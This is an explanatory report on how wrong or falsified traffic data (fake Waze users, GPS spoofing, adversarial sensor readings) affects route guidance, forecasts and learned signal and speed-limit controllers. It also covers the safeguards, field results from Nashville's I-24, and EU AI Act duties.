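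Repeated alarms justify ignoring a sender for the rest of its time at the junction and reporting it. For data that arrives over the mobile network, 5GAA proposes a similar escalation, from flagging messages to quarantining them and finally blocking the source. Revoking a sender's credentials needs the strongest evidence, preferably from several independent reporters, because it affects the driver everywhere. A sender that keeps reporting false positions may just have a broken satellite receiver that needs repair.

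## Wrong data in route guidance and traffic forecasts

A false reading at a traffic signal mostly affects the junction that the signal controls. In route guidance, a false reading can affect roads far from the sensor, because drivers who avoid a reported jam take other roads. Their choices change the traffic that the service measures next.

### Two roads and a faulty sensor

Suppose 1,000 cars travel between the same two places and can take a main road or a side road. If x cars take the main road and y take the side road, the travel times in minutes are

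main road = 10 + x/100

side road = 14 + y/100

With accurate information, drivers move to the quicker road until both roads take the same time. Each takes 17 minutes when 700 cars use the main road and 300 use the side road.

A sensor fault on the main road now makes the navigation service overstate the travel time there by 4 minutes. Drivers switch to the side road until the two displayed times match, which happens after 200 cars have moved. The 500 drivers still on the main road need 15 minutes, two fewer than before, and the 500 on the side road need 19, two more than before, so the average is still 17.

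If the false delay is 8 minutes, 400 cars move. The 300 drivers left on the main road need 13 minutes, the 700 on the side road need 21, and the average rises to 18.6. In general, if the main road appears e minutes slower than it is,

average = 17 − 0.2e + 0.05e²

The middle term is a gain because slightly too many drivers take the main road to begin with. They choose the road that is quicker for them and ignore the delay they add for everyone else on it. A false delay of 2 minutes happens to produce the best split, 600 and 400, which averages 16.8 minutes. The last term is the delay from crowding the side road. It grows with the square of the error, so it outweighs the gain once the error passes 4 minutes.

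A small error is harmless only if it shifts traffic in the right direction. If the fault instead made the side road look 4 minutes slower, 200 more cars would use the main road and the average trip would take 18.6 minutes.

The fault is also hard to notice from the displayed times. With the false 8 minutes added, the app shows 21 minutes for both roads, as it would if traffic had settled normally. The error can be detected from trips on the main road, which take 13 minutes instead of the displayed 21, but fewer drivers make those trips as more of them follow the app's advice.

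The number of drivers who follow the advice limits the damage. If only 200 of the 700 drivers on the main road used the app, a false delay reported there could divert at most 200 cars, and the average would not exceed 17 minutes.

### When drivers stop believing the advice

Ka and Ukkusuri (2026), in *Day-to-Day Traffic Network Modeling under Route-Guidance Misinformation*, derive a similar rule for two identical roads. Traffic already splits between them in the best way, so a small error only adds delay, and doubling the error roughly quadruples the lost time. Doubling how closely drivers follow the advice has a similar effect.

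They also simulated 200 days of traffic on the Sioux Falls network, a standard test map with 76 road links. On 50 of those days, the guidance understated travel times on routes that used any of ten important links. The table shows how much total travel time rose on average over the 50 days.

| Understatement of travel time | Drivers keep trusting the guidance | Drivers can lose trust |
|---|---|---|
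| 30% | +6.2% | +6.0% |
| 50% | +15.9% | +4.9% |
| 70% | +31.6% | +2.8% |
| 100% | +65.3% | +5.6% |

When drivers keep trusting the guidance, harm grows roughly with the square of the error. The largest error is 3.3 times the smallest and causes 10.5 times as much harm, close to the 11 times that the square rule predicts.

When simulated drivers can lose trust in the guidance, a moderate error does more harm than most larger ones. Drivers start to discount the guidance only when its average error exceeds six minutes, so they keep following bad advice when the error is smaller. With larger errors, they gradually fall back on their own experience. In the case with the largest error, travel time was up by about 54% at its peak before drivers lost trust in the guidance.

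After the largest error ended, traffic recovered immediately, but drivers' trust took about 77 days to recover. During that period, drivers would have been inclined to ignore an accurate warning about a closed road.

The trust settings are illustrative and don't come from measurements of real drivers, so the 77 days are only a rough guide. The model also assumes that connected and automated cars lose trust in bad guidance, which a real car would do only if it were designed to. Without any loss of trust, the harm from the 70% error rose from 29% with no connected and automated cars to 66.5% with only those cars on the road.

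The location of the error also mattered. When Ka and Ukkusuri chose the ten links at random, a 30% understatement had no measurable effect.

### Missing closures and misplaced drivers

Average travel time does not measure the danger of a map that shows a road that no longer exists. In September 2022, Philip Paxson drowned in Hickory, North Carolina, after driving off a bridge that had collapsed years earlier. His family sued Google in 2023, alleging that Google Maps had directed him over the bridge and that people had already told the company about the collapse. State troopers said the site also had no barriers or warning signs.

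Traffic data may not reveal that a bridge has collapsed. No cars are crossing it, so no phones report low speeds there. If the software treats a lack of reports as a clear road, the bridge looks like a good route. A navigation service therefore needs closure reports from road authorities or the public, and someone has to act on them.

Errors can also come from the satellite signals that phones use to find their position. Jamming drowns out the signals and leaves the phone without a position. Spoofing replaces them with false ones, so the phone reports the wrong place as if it were correct. In April 2024, Israel's military was disrupting satellite positioning to defend against missiles and drones. As a side effect, navigation apps showed some drivers in Tel Aviv as being in Beirut.

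An error of that size is obvious, but a smaller one might not be. Ka and Ukkusuri cite a 2018 study in which spoofing misled car navigation without the user noticing. The error can also spread to other drivers. Tavori, Turkcan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Digital Eyes on the Road* that false positions and speeds from affected devices can end up in the traffic data that a service shows to everyone.

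### Staged traffic jams

The best-known false traffic jam was an art performance in Berlin. In *Google Maps Hacks*, Weckert (2020) describes pulling 99 second-hand smartphones in a handcart, which turned a green street red on Google Maps. Weckert says such a jam sends cars onto other routes, but did not measure whether any driver changed course. According to Android Authority, the jam appeared only while the street was otherwise empty, and Maps showed normal traffic if even one vehicle passed at normal speed.

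Researchers had shown a similar weakness in the navigation app Waze years earlier, using software that posed as drivers. Tavori and colleagues describe a March 2014 demonstration in which students made Waze show a nonexistent jam and suggest other routes. The students used campus roads to limit the effect on the public. *Exploiting Social Navigation* (2014), by its own account the first study of such an attack, proposes countering it by checking information from the mobile network and looking for unusual user behaviour.

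Wang, Wang and colleagues (2015), in *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services*, tested Waze on remote roads in the early hours. A Sybil device is one of many false identities that one person controls. The researchers stopped whenever a real user came near. On an empty road, a single fake car could make Waze show a traffic jam, and Waze rerouted the researchers' own test user around it. The jam disappeared from the map within two to five minutes after traffic returned to normal speed.

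The false accidents also appeared on Google Maps, which takes some reports from Waze, but the false traffic jams did not. A driver who compared the two apps would therefore have seen the false accident on both and taken it as confirmed, although both apps had the same source.

The researchers reported their findings to Google. They estimated that an update in April 2016 reduced the location data the Waze app sends by nearly a factor of ten. The update mainly protected users' privacy, because the researchers had also found that fake users could follow real ones. In their view, the problem of fake devices still needed a practical solution.

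### False jams and false alerts across a city

Testing a large fake traffic jam on real drivers would be unethical, so estimates of its effect on a city come from simulation. In *On the Impact of Sybil-based Attacks on Mobile Crowdsensing for Transportation*, Söderhäll, Alimadadi and Papadimitratos (2025) simulated a day of traffic in Ingolstadt, Germany, with 187,500 vehicles, half of them using a navigation app. Fake users equal to 3% of the app's users raised average travel time by up to 20%.

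The figure comes from app users whose normal route included the falsified roads, so it probably does not apply to the whole city. For users who avoided those roads, the researchers compared only the part of the trip that had changed. The simulated app also averaged all reported speeds without filtering out false ones. The effect shrank as more genuine users drove on the falsified roads, which fits the experience in Berlin. Falsifying traffic data is easier on a quiet road but diverts fewer people.

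False information can also reach drivers directly rather than through traffic data. For *Traffic networks are vulnerable to disinformation attacks*, Waniek, Raman and colleagues (2021) asked people to rate from 0 to 10 how likely they were to act on false messages. The table shows the share who answered 6 or higher.

| False message | Would act on it | Would forward it |
|---|---|---|
| Text alert about an accident | 89% | 55% |
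| Road-closed sign | 97% | Not asked |
| Text advertising a one-day sale | 50% | 47% |

People may not act as they say they would, so Waniek and colleagues simulated a range of response rates in a model of Chicago with more than 5 million trips a day. False alerts about ten locations lasted 24 hours, and the drivers who believed them took the shortest route that avoided those locations.

When half the drivers believed the alerts, 9.3% of trips took longer and 7.3% became quicker. Some trips became quicker for the same reason as in the two-road example, where drivers who stayed on the main road gained when others left it. With ten randomly chosen locations, about 5.5% of trips became slower and about the same share became quicker.

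Some trips were delayed far more than the average. About 1,100 trips took at least an hour longer when a quarter of drivers believed the alerts, and about 29,300 did when three-quarters believed them, still less than 0.6% of all trips. When the ten locations were all in the business district, the disruption reached as far as 2 kilometres from the nearest one.

False messages that attract traffic work differently because they send drivers to the same place. In the simulation of a fake sale at a shop in central Chicago, only 10% of nearby drivers (about 20,000 vehicles) responded. Traffic rose sharply around the shop, but most trips that stayed more than a kilometre away had almost no delay.

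The simulated drivers chose the shortest route by distance and stayed on it however bad the traffic became. Real drivers would take another road, or their apps would reroute them, so the hour-long delays are probably overestimates. Choosing routes without regard to traffic also distributes cars poorly across the simulated roads from the start, which may explain some of the quicker trips.

Waniek and colleagues also prove that finding the most damaging set of locations is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. This is weak protection, because the simple rule they used to pick locations caused these delays without finding the worst set. They recommend that navigation apps let people near a reported incident confirm or deny it, as Waze does.

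### Catching false traffic data

A navigation service can look for fake users by checking whether their phones have been near real ones. In Wang and colleagues' proposal, two phones that come close to each other exchange a signed record of the encounter, and over time these records form a network. Simulated phones can't physically come near real ones, so fake users connect to the rest of the network only through the few real phones the attacker carries.

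In a simulation with 10,000 genuine users and 1,000 fake ones that all relied on one real phone, the method ranked a random fake user as more suspicious than a random genuine one more than 98% of the time. The owner of the fake users needed at least 500 real phones to make the method no better than guessing. Small groups were somewhat harder to find, and the figure fell to 90% for a group of 20. The method would not detect Weckert's cart, because its phones were all real even though they did not represent cars.

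Roadside cameras can show whether reported congestion is real. Tavori and colleagues compare vehicle counts from more than 200 street cameras in Manhattan with congestion data from TomTom, a navigation company. Their software learns how the two normally vary together at each location and raises an alert when the reported congestion rises without a matching change on camera. When they added artificial congestion to the data, the software detected 91.5% of moderate falsifications and about 99% of stronger ones.

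Many streets have no camera. When the researchers left one camera out, the neighbouring junctions still gave a usable indication of heavy traffic 96.7% of the time. Manhattan's cameras are unusually dense, however, and a suburb would have fewer nearby ones to rely on. Snow and glare, which already cause trouble at traffic signals, would affect this check too.

A person who knows about a detector can adapt to it. Eghtesad, Vorobeychik and Laszka (2026), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks in Vehicular Routing*, therefore train their detector against a simulated adversary that adapts. The adversary earns a reward for total travel time. The detector tries to minimise

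total travel time + C × number of false alarms

where C is a fixed cost per false alarm. The training alternates between the two sides. The adversary learns the best response to the detectors so far, and then the detector learns the best response to the adversaries so far. This continues until neither side can gain much by changing, a situation known as a Nash equilibrium. The aim is a detector whose worst case is tolerable, even if it isn't the best against any one kind of falsification.

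The researchers tested the detector on Sioux Falls and two smaller artificial networks. Against the worst adversary found in training, total travel time apparently stayed within 24% to 38% of normal, depending on the network. (This reading is uncertain because the paper says in one place that the detector limits the deviations "by" these amounts, but it compares them with normal traffic, and its conclusion says "to 34%".) The detector did 4%, 14% and 34% better than the best alternative defence on the three networks. It also remained effective against simpler falsifications that it had not trained on.

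These results are useful for a worst case, but the simulation's setup favoured the detector in two ways. An alarm stopped all false data at once, whereas a real service would first have to work out which data to discard. Traffic demand also varied by only 0.05% between runs, so the detector had little chance to learn to distinguish a false jam from, for example, real traffic after a football match.

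### Forecasts with missing sensors

Navigation services also use traffic forecasts, and researchers usually test forecasting models on complete sensor data. *A Sparsity Analysis of Traffic Forecasting Architectures* trained four models on complete data from Californian freeways to predict the next hour's vehicle counts, speeds and occupancy. It then tested them with the readings of randomly chosen sensors set to zero.

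The errors in the table are averages for the larger network, which has 307 sensors, and are given in standard deviations of the measured values. A forecast counts as unusable when its average error exceeds a limit equivalent to about 10% of the typical values.

| Model | Error with all sensors | Error with 10% missing | Unusable from, larger network | Unusable from, smaller network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
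| D2STGNN | 0.159 | 0.666 | 4% missing | 11% missing |
| Mamba4Traffic | 0.167 | 0.320 | 11% missing | 16% missing |
| DCRNN | 0.218 | 0.408 | 6% missing | 9% missing |
| Trafformer | 0.229 | 0.412 | 4% missing | 12% missing |

D2STGNN was the most accurate model with all sensors working, but with a tenth of them missing its error more than quadrupled and it became the least accurate. A city that chose its model by the usual ranking, which assumes all sensors work, would have picked the worst one for the conditions it was likely to meet. Mamba4Traffic was almost as accurate with all sensors working and lost much less accuracy when some were missing.

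Trafformer's error grew the most slowly overall relative to its starting point, but its forecasts for the larger network were among the first to become unusable. Its error on that network started closer to the limit, so a small increase was enough to exceed it.

All four models failed before 17% of sensors were missing. In the San Francisco Bay Area, 47% of freeway loop detectors were not working in mid-2025. However, services don't normally feed raw zeros to a forecasting model, and filling the gaps with estimates or the last good reading would probably have helped. The test also didn't cover sensors stuck on a high value. *Latent Channel Completion for Forecasting in Sensor Networks with Failed Detectors* (2026) notes that such benchmarks measure fragility but don't remove it, and looks for changes to the models that would restore the lost accuracy.

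### Forecasts from falsified readings

Deliberately false readings can cause larger errors than missing ones, because a forecasting model can amplify a small error in its input. Zhang (2026), in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph-Based Traffic Forecasting*, gives an example from a Bay Area freeway where traffic was flowing at 68 mph, but false readings put the speed on a five-mile stretch at about 59 mph. The table shows the speeds that different versions of a forecasting model then predicted, and the travel times they imply.

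| Version of the model | Predicted speed | Time for five miles |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 31 mph | 9.7 minutes |
| Trained on this kind of false reading | 54 mph | 5.6 minutes |
| Same training plus a detector | 60 mph | 5.0 minutes |

The true time was 4.4 minutes. The undefended model predicted more than twice that, although the readings were only 14% too low. A modest slowdown is often the start of a jam, and the model had learned to predict that traffic would keep slowing.

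This error would barely change the usual score, which is the average error across the network. The false slowdown targeted the forecasts for five of the network's 325 sensors, although some neighbouring sensors also gave false readings. If only those five forecasts are wrong, by 37 mph each, the average error rises by less than 0.6 mph. A city that monitors only the average could miss a false forecast that diverts drivers from a clear freeway.

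The standard defence is adversarial training, which exposes the model to harmful false readings while it learns. It works best when those readings resemble the falsified data the model later receives. Zhang took models trained on small errors of any shape and tested them on false readings that imitated real congestion. In five of 15 combinations of model and road data, they did worse than models without adversarial training. Zhang calls the training nearly useless against such readings, which slightly overstates the problem, since it cut the error by about half or more in two other combinations.

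Training on imitation congestion itself worked much better, and adding a detector improved forecasts further in 13 of the 15 combinations. The detector looks for readings that don't fit with those upstream and downstream, or that change faster than traffic can. It flags these readings to the forecasting model, which can then give them less weight, rather than replacing them. The detector's advantage was usually larger when the false readings covered a wider area than in training.

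Errors remained large even with defences. For one model on the Bay Area data, the average error on the falsified stretch was 41 mph without defences, 14 mph with training, and 12 mph with both training and the detector. When the readings were not falsified, the average error was 2 mph.

The detector flagged between 62% and 100% of the false readings and none of the slowest quarter of genuine ones. This is encouraging because mistaking a real jam for a false one would be a serious fault. But the slowest quarter is probably mostly ordinary rush hours. A sudden crash is rarer and looks more like falsified data, and Zhang acknowledges that the detector could flag a genuine event.

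Other studies also find limited benefits from adversarial training. In *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* (2026), false readings raised the error on San Francisco traffic data nearly sixfold. Adversarial training reduced that error by about 5% and made forecasts from unaltered data about 6% worse. *Multi-Grained Temporal-Spatial Graph Learning for Stable Traffic Flow Forecasting* (2025) found that adversarial training helped slightly with random noise, but found no significant evidence that it helped with missing data.

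## Safeguards between a bad decision and the street

Some bad readings get past every check and repair, and learned software that acts on them will sometimes choose badly. The software only requests a phase, however. The signal controller in the roadside cabinet applies its own fixed timings to the request, and a separate device monitors the lamps. Together they prevent most of the collisions that a bad choice could cause, but they do much less to prevent long waits.

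### Timings the software cannot change

If a flickering detector causes the learned software to select a different phase every second, the signal controller still holds each green for its minimum and then runs the full yellow and all-red. With 5-second greens and 5-second clearance intervals, the junction spends half its time changing phases and queues grow, but cross traffic never gets a green before the junction has had time to clear.

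These timings don't affect which approach gets the green. They also don't stop a green from ending just as a fast vehicle reaches the distance where its driver hesitates between stopping and continuing.

A maximum green time does not guarantee that every phase gets served. The timer normally starts only when a conflicting phase has a call, so if a dead detector on the side street places no call, the main road can stay green indefinitely. Even with working detectors, the maximum only makes the controller end the current phase. A learned controller that may choose any phase next could alternate between the two busiest and never serve a third.

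A fixed order closes that gap. If every phase gets a turn in each cycle, then

longest red for phase i = cᵢ + Σ (Gⱼ + cⱼ), over all other phases j

where G is a phase's maximum green and c its clearance interval. With maximum greens of 60, 20, 40 and 20 seconds and 5 seconds of clearance after each, a phase with a 20-second maximum is red for at most 140 seconds. A controller that chooses phases freely needs an extra rule to get a similar bound, for example that a call older than two minutes goes next. A dead detector defeats that rule too, unless something else places the call.

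### The conflict monitor

A conflict monitor measures the voltage on the lamp circuits, so it responds to the lights drivers actually get, whatever the controller meant to show. A technician sets it up with a list of the movements that may have green together. If two movements not listed as a pair both get green for more than about half a second, the monitor overrides the controller, and the signals flash in the United States or normally go dark in Britain. Many monitors also react to an approach with no light, or to a yellow that is missing or far too short.

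The monitor has its own hardware and its own list of which lights may be green together, so an error in the learned software can't disable it. But it allows any legal sequence of lights, including one that never gives the side street a green light, and it generally doesn't check whether pedestrians had enough time to cross. If the list is wrong, the monitor can also allow conflicting green lights.

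A monitor that trips needlessly can also do harm, because it leaves the junction with flashing or dark signals. In *MalLight*, Yang, Xie and colleagues (2024) simulated part of New York with fixed-time signals and blacked out one junction. The number of vehicles getting through it fell by nearly 30%, and junctions up to three blocks away also lost traffic. Flashing or dark signals also carry a crash risk.

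Cities usually respond to a dark signal by sending someone to direct traffic, which takes time. Yang and colleagues instead train the learned controllers at other junctions to hold traffic back. Each controller's reward is

reward = −(own pressure + weighted pressure at the dark junctions)

where pressure is the difference between the number of cars queueing on the way in and on the way out. With nine cars on the way in and seven on the way out, it is 2. On a simulated Hangzhou network with dark signals, the number of vehicles getting through fell by 13% with this method and by 42.8% with an ordinary learned controller. The simulation assumes that the detectors at the dark junction still work. A power cut could easily take out both.

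### Removing forbidden choices in advance

Action masking removes forbidden choices before the learned controller picks. The controller then takes the best of what is left:

chosen phase = the allowed phase a with the highest Q(s, a)

Suppose the values are 60 for a left turn, 55 for the main road and 40 for the side street, and the signal plan doesn't allow the left turn to come next. With a mask, the AI controller selects the main road. Without one, it requests the left turn, and the signal controller rejects the request. Ten seconds later the traffic has hardly changed, so the AI controller may well repeat the request. Each rejection is harmless on its own, but a series of them can leave the junction stuck on one phase.

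Al Rafi and colleagues built this problem into their benchmark. The simulated signals ignored any forbidden request and held the current phase. Under three of the five sets of rules, about 43% of phase changes were forbidden. Every remedy they combined with masking reduced the lost time more than it did alone.

*Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2025), which tests masks for self-driving cars in a simulator, also describes an earlier signal controller by other researchers. That controller's mask is built from a map of all the legal phase changes and guarantees safety in advance, but only as far as the rules in the map go. If those rules let the controller skip a side street, it can skip it every time, so drivers there could wait endlessly unless someone adds a rule about waiting.

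The same study criticises many masks in driving research for applying fixed rules that ignore the current situation. Such rules are partly an advantage at a junction with unreliable detectors. A mask that uses only the current phase and the controller's clock works just as well when every detector has failed. But if a mask forbids ending a green while a vehicle is close to the stop line, it stops working when the detector that should register the vehicle fails.

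A strict mask can also block every available action. When this happens in one lane-changing system that the study cites, the car reverts to adaptive cruise control. A junction needs a similar fallback, and holding the current green indefinitely is a poor choice.

Masking normally runs in the same software as the learned controller, or close to it, so one programming error could affect both. Masking is best seen as a way to make the learned controller work well within the rules, which the cabinet still has to enforce.

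### How a junction falls back

Fallback means switching to a simpler mode that needs less data. A typical sequence runs like this:

1. A detector fails a check, for example because it has stayed on or off for longer than is plausible at that time of day. A late or missing message from the learned software can also start the process.
2. The signal controller puts the affected phase on recall and serves it every cycle. If all the detectors are dead, every phase goes on recall and gets its turn.
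3. If too little data is left for the learned software to choose sensibly, the signals drop to actuated control with the remaining detectors, or to a timetable stored in the cabinet. A stored timetable needs only a clock, so it also survives a broken link to the control centre.
4. If the signal controller itself fails, or the conflict monitor trips, the signals flash or go dark until someone repairs them.

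Recall can give a phase its minimum green or its maximum, and neither suits every street. A 5-second minimum wastes little time on an empty side street. But if ten cars are waiting and each needs about two seconds, most of them miss the green, and the queue can grow every cycle. A 20-second maximum would clear the queue, but it would keep everyone else at red for 15 more seconds, even when the side street is empty.

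With a learned controller, the signal controller or the mask has to enforce recall. If the software only receives a signal that a vehicle is present, it can still skip the phase in favor of, say, twelve cars on the main road.

The hardest choice is when to abandon the learned controller. The benchmark results of Al Rafi and colleagues support basing that choice on which detectors are dead rather than on how many.

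The system also needs a rule for returning to normal operation, because detectors often recover and then fail again. If it switched immediately at every failure and recovery, a loop that drops out for one minute in every five would cause 24 mode changes an hour. If it required ten good minutes before returning, the junction would stay in fallback until the loop was fixed. A junction that changes its plan can take several cycles to get back in step with its neighbours, so the system should avoid unnecessary switching.

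After a conflict, a technician normally has to reset the monitor, which gives someone a chance to find the cause. The *Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices*, the national US standard for signs and signals, covers how signals return from flashing to normal operation. If all approaches were flashing red, it recommends about six seconds of steady red before the first green. If the main road was flashing yellow, normal operation starts with the main road's green.

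### Defects in the layer that should contain the errors

All of this depends on the signal controller's software enforcing its rules correctly. In *A Systematic Security Analysis of Traffic Signal Controllers*, Gao and Liu (2026) tested whether three open-source controllers do this and found 17 defects. One of the controllers was developed with the City of Helsinki and another with US government funding, and both have run in trials at real junctions.

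Ten of them involve things such as missing access controls and unchecked settings. The other seven need no attacker, because they arise in ordinary operation or when a component fails:

| Cause | Effect |
|---|---|
| Clearance timed from the wrong moment | 7.1 seconds of clearance where the plan required 8 |
| Clearance times present in the settings but missing from the phase logic | 54 clearances too short, across 19 pairs of movements |
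| Crossing movements missing from the list of conflicts | Conflicting greens for three pairs of movements |
| Incomplete check at start-up | Rapid phase changes and conflicting greens |
| Main and backup controllers out of step at start-up | The two disagree about phases and lights |
| Loss of the backup controller not acted on | The main controller stays green and reports a valid state |
| Memory error during a routine status check | The backup software uses data that no longer exists |

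The remaining ten faults also had serious effects. An unchecked setting halved the time for pedestrians. Another fault left one phase without a green throughout a ten-minute test. After a software fix, that phase got its green in 28 seconds.

Gao and Liu ran the original software without signal cabinets, so they didn't test the conflict monitors, and their results don't show that drivers would have faced conflicting greens. A correctly programmed monitor should have detected those and set the signals flashing. It would probably have missed the 7.1-second clearance, since monitors check for a grossly short yellow rather than each site's full clearance time. It would most likely have missed the halved pedestrian time and the ten-minute wait too.

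The missing conflicts are the most worrying item in the table. If an engineer had copied the same incomplete list into the monitor, both layers would have allowed the same conflicting green signals. Gao and Liu's tests could expose the omission because they also derived conflicts from the junction's geometry, independently of the controller's list. A city could run the same check before switching a junction on.

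One of the three systems had a main controller and a backup to check it, each written in a different programming language. This arrangement had several defects, including a check that compared the wrong lights. A second controller adds little safety if nobody tests whether it reacts when the first one is wrong.

The three controllers are a small sample, and the findings aren't direct evidence about commercial products. But they show that a conventional controller can be unsafe even when its rules are simple enough to read.

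### Learned speed limits near Nashville

The most detailed field evidence on how such safeguards work around a learned system comes from Interstate 24, a busy motorway near Nashville. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed ...* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes software that replaced a rule-based program for setting variable speed limits on 17 miles of the road on 8 March 2024. Every 30 seconds, the software chooses a limit of 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 mph for each of 67 overhead gantries, mainly to slow drivers down before they reach a queue.

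For each gantry, the software uses the speed and occupancy from a nearby radar, the same readings for the next gantry upstream, and the limit it has just chosen for the next gantry downstream. It works through the gantries one by one, starting at the downstream end. Several safeguards restrict the result:

- A mask removes any limit more than 10 mph above the one at the next gantry downstream. Drivers who approach a queue see 60, 50, 40 and 30, and not 70 followed by 30.
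- If the software picks 30 or 70 mph and traffic is moving at a clearly different speed, a correction brings the limit closer to the measured speed.
- No limit can exceed the legal maximum for that stretch.
- If one gantry would show a higher limit than both its neighbours, it drops to the higher of the two.
- The traffic centre's own software checks the limits again before it posts them.

The developers also ran the learned software on live data for more than two months before it controlled any signs, and each new version goes through a similar test for about a month. A test like this would also be sensible before returning control to learned software after a long fallback.

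The software fills in missing readings by interpolation before it makes a decision. The radars stand about 0.3 miles apart, so if one fails, there are usually others close by. Each reading is also an average over 90 seconds, which reduces noise. The published results don't include a test with many radars out at once, and neither interpolation nor averaging would detect a radar that reports a plausible but wrong speed.

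The rules limit some of the damage from a faulty radar. If it reports free-flowing traffic in the middle of a long queue, the gantries on both sides still show 30, so the mask allows at most 40, and the rule about neighbours lowers that to 30. If it reports a jam that doesn't exist, its gantry shows 30 and the mask forces the three gantries before it to show no more than 40, 50 and 60, so one false reading lowers the limit along nearly two miles of open road. The safeguards therefore correct a missed queue, which is dangerous, better than a false jam, which is merely annoying. But they don't help when a queue is so short that only the faulty radar could have detected it.

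Zhang and colleagues report that gantries displayed the learned software's choice unchanged about 98% of the time, excluding gantries with a lower legal maximum. That figure includes the many quiet hours when the right speed limit is 70. In the eastbound peak it was 86.5%, so the later safeguards changed about one decision in seven. Neither figure shows how often the mask had already removed the software's first preference.

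#### Warnings and the quality of the data

The researchers compared the limits on 15 weekday mornings in June 2024 with detailed speed data from 276 cameras along four miles of the road. A sign should show 30 mph if a driver who passes it will meet traffic slower than that before the next sign. The learned software did this in 88.6% of these cases. The old rule-based program, which ran in the background on the same radar data, would have done so in 74.4%. The rate of false warnings was under 2% for both.

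When the researchers scored the learned software against the same radar data it had used, it appeared to get 98.0% right. An agency with only the radars would have missed most of the software's errors.

The same software also did better with speeds from the cameras, giving 94.0% of the warnings it should have, so coarse readings accounted for nearly half of the warnings it had missed without them. Few other studies measure how much imperfect data degrades a safety function on a real road.

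#### Crashes

The crash results are much less clear. The abstract by Zhang and colleagues gives a 26% reduction in the crash rate, but their table shows 14%. Crashes at times when the signs showed a reduced limit, or would have shown one, fell from 18.4 a month in the year before the signs went live in June 2023 to 15.8 in the year after. Crashes at other times rose by 12%, from 23.6 a month to 26.5, and the 26% appears to be the difference between the two changes.

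Total crashes went from 42.0 a month to 42.3. Traffic grew by 6.6%, so crashes per vehicle fell by about 5%. The learned software ran for less than four months of that second year, so the 14% mostly reflects the rule-based program. Yet the headline of the U.S. Department of Transportation's July 2026 summary, *Deploying an Artificial Intelligence-based Decision Support System (AI-DSS) with Variable Speed Limits*, attributes the 14% to the AI-based system.

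*ATCMTD Final Report for the TDOT Artificial Intelligence-Based Decision Support System (DSS)* (Castro and Barbour, 2025), the state's own evaluation, separates the phases. The table compares each phase with the average for the same months in earlier years.

| Phase | All primary crashes | Serious-injury crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| New signs, before the decision software (June to September 2023) | 448 → 369 | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
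| Rule-based software (September 2023 to February 2024) | 827 → 822 | 14 → 17 | 5 → 3 |
| Learned software (March to December 2024) | 1,528 → 1,283 | 27 → 30 | 9 → 8 |

Crashes fell by 16% in the learned phase, and rear-end crashes fell by 23%, but crashes had also fallen by 18% in the first phase, before the decision software started. Serious-injury crashes rose from 27 to 30 in the learned phase, which could easily be chance. The report estimates that the total cost of crashes rose by $32 million in that phase and attributes this mainly to serious injuries. But an increase of three, at the report's own value of about $1.25 million each, would explain less than $4 million of the rise.

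Crash records are also unreliable. Over about five months, the police-based database contained only 45% of the crashes that the cameras detected on the stretch of road they covered, so a change in reporting habits could look like a change in safety.

A separate evaluation, *Evaluating the Impacts of I-24 Smart Corridor Strategies* (Gu and Han, 2025), found that secondary crashes, which happen in the aftermath of an earlier one, fell by 13.8%, compared with the 50% reported by Zhang and colleagues. Serious-injury crashes fell by 18.1%, but peak congestion started 20 to 30 minutes earlier and lasted 30 to 60 minutes longer, probably because the system is cautious. Drivers in the fast lane often ignored the limits. The evaluation covers the signs as a whole and doesn't separate learned from rule-based control.

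In Nashville, a learned controller has run on a real road within fixed limits and warned drivers better than the program it replaced. The crash data are not yet enough to determine how many crashes the learning itself prevented.

### What the rules require

Rules for signal equipment mostly concern the lights. In the United States, the *Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices* prohibits changing the length of the yellow from cycle to cycle within a timing plan. A learned controller may therefore choose the phase and the length of its green, but it can't shorten the yellow even if its readings suggest an empty road. The industry standard NEMA TS 2 specifies the cabinet equipment, including the conflict monitor. Agencies usually make such standards binding by writing them into contracts.

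In Europe, EN 12675 sets functional safety requirements for signal controllers, including protection against conflicting greens, and EN 50556 covers signal systems as a whole. These standards suit a layered design because they apply regardless of which software requests the phase. They offer much less protection against a controller that stays within every timing limit but keeps traffic on one street waiting far too long.

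The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 classes AI as high-risk if it is a safety component in the management and operation of road traffic. Providers of such systems must manage risks, keep logs, allow human oversight and make the system resilient to faults and deliberately manipulated inputs. The Act mentions backup and fail-safe plans as one way to achieve this resilience. Providers of these systems assess their own compliance, without an outside body.

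It is less clear which traffic systems count. The Act's recitals describe safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect people or property but that the infrastructure doesn't need to function. Software that lowers speed limits to prevent crashes, as in Nashville, seems to fit. A learned controller that only allocates green time on top of a fixed clearance interval is harder to classify, because its maker could argue that the layers beneath it provide the safety. That argument gets stronger as those layers improve, but a controller that keeps people waiting too long at a red light can still lead some of them to cross against it.

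As adopted, the Act applies these duties from 2 August 2026. Systems already in use before then are covered only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the duties for this category to 2 December 2027 at the latest. A city buying a controller should take the binding date from the current consolidated text of the Act, not the 2024 version.

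## Consequences for road safety

Fixed clearance intervals and conflict monitors stop most bad sensor readings from producing conflicting greens. The remaining harm is mostly indirect. A driver waits too long and takes a risk, a green ends at a bad moment for a fast car, a slow pedestrian doesn't get the extra crossing time a working sensor would have provided, or the signal goes dark. The evidence is good for some of these causes of harm and limited for others. Most crash studies cover signals in general, so they can link poor timing to crashes but can't show how often a faulty detector caused it.

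### Queues that don't clear

A split failure occurs when a green light ends before the waiting queue clears. A detector that misses half the queue can cause one, which gives drivers who missed the green a reason to hurry through the next yellow.

The National Academies' *Crash Modification Factors for Automated Traffic Signal Performance Measures* (2026) compared crash records from 2021 to 2023 with signal data from up to 109 approaches in North Carolina, Georgia and Utah. Rates of fatal and injury crashes were higher where more vehicles entered on yellow, slightly higher where split failures were more common, and lower where the signals were well timed for arriving groups of vehicles. The report cites a similar result from Kabir and colleagues (2021), who studied 121 junctions in Ohio and found 1.12% fewer crashes for each 1% increase in the share of vehicles arriving on green.

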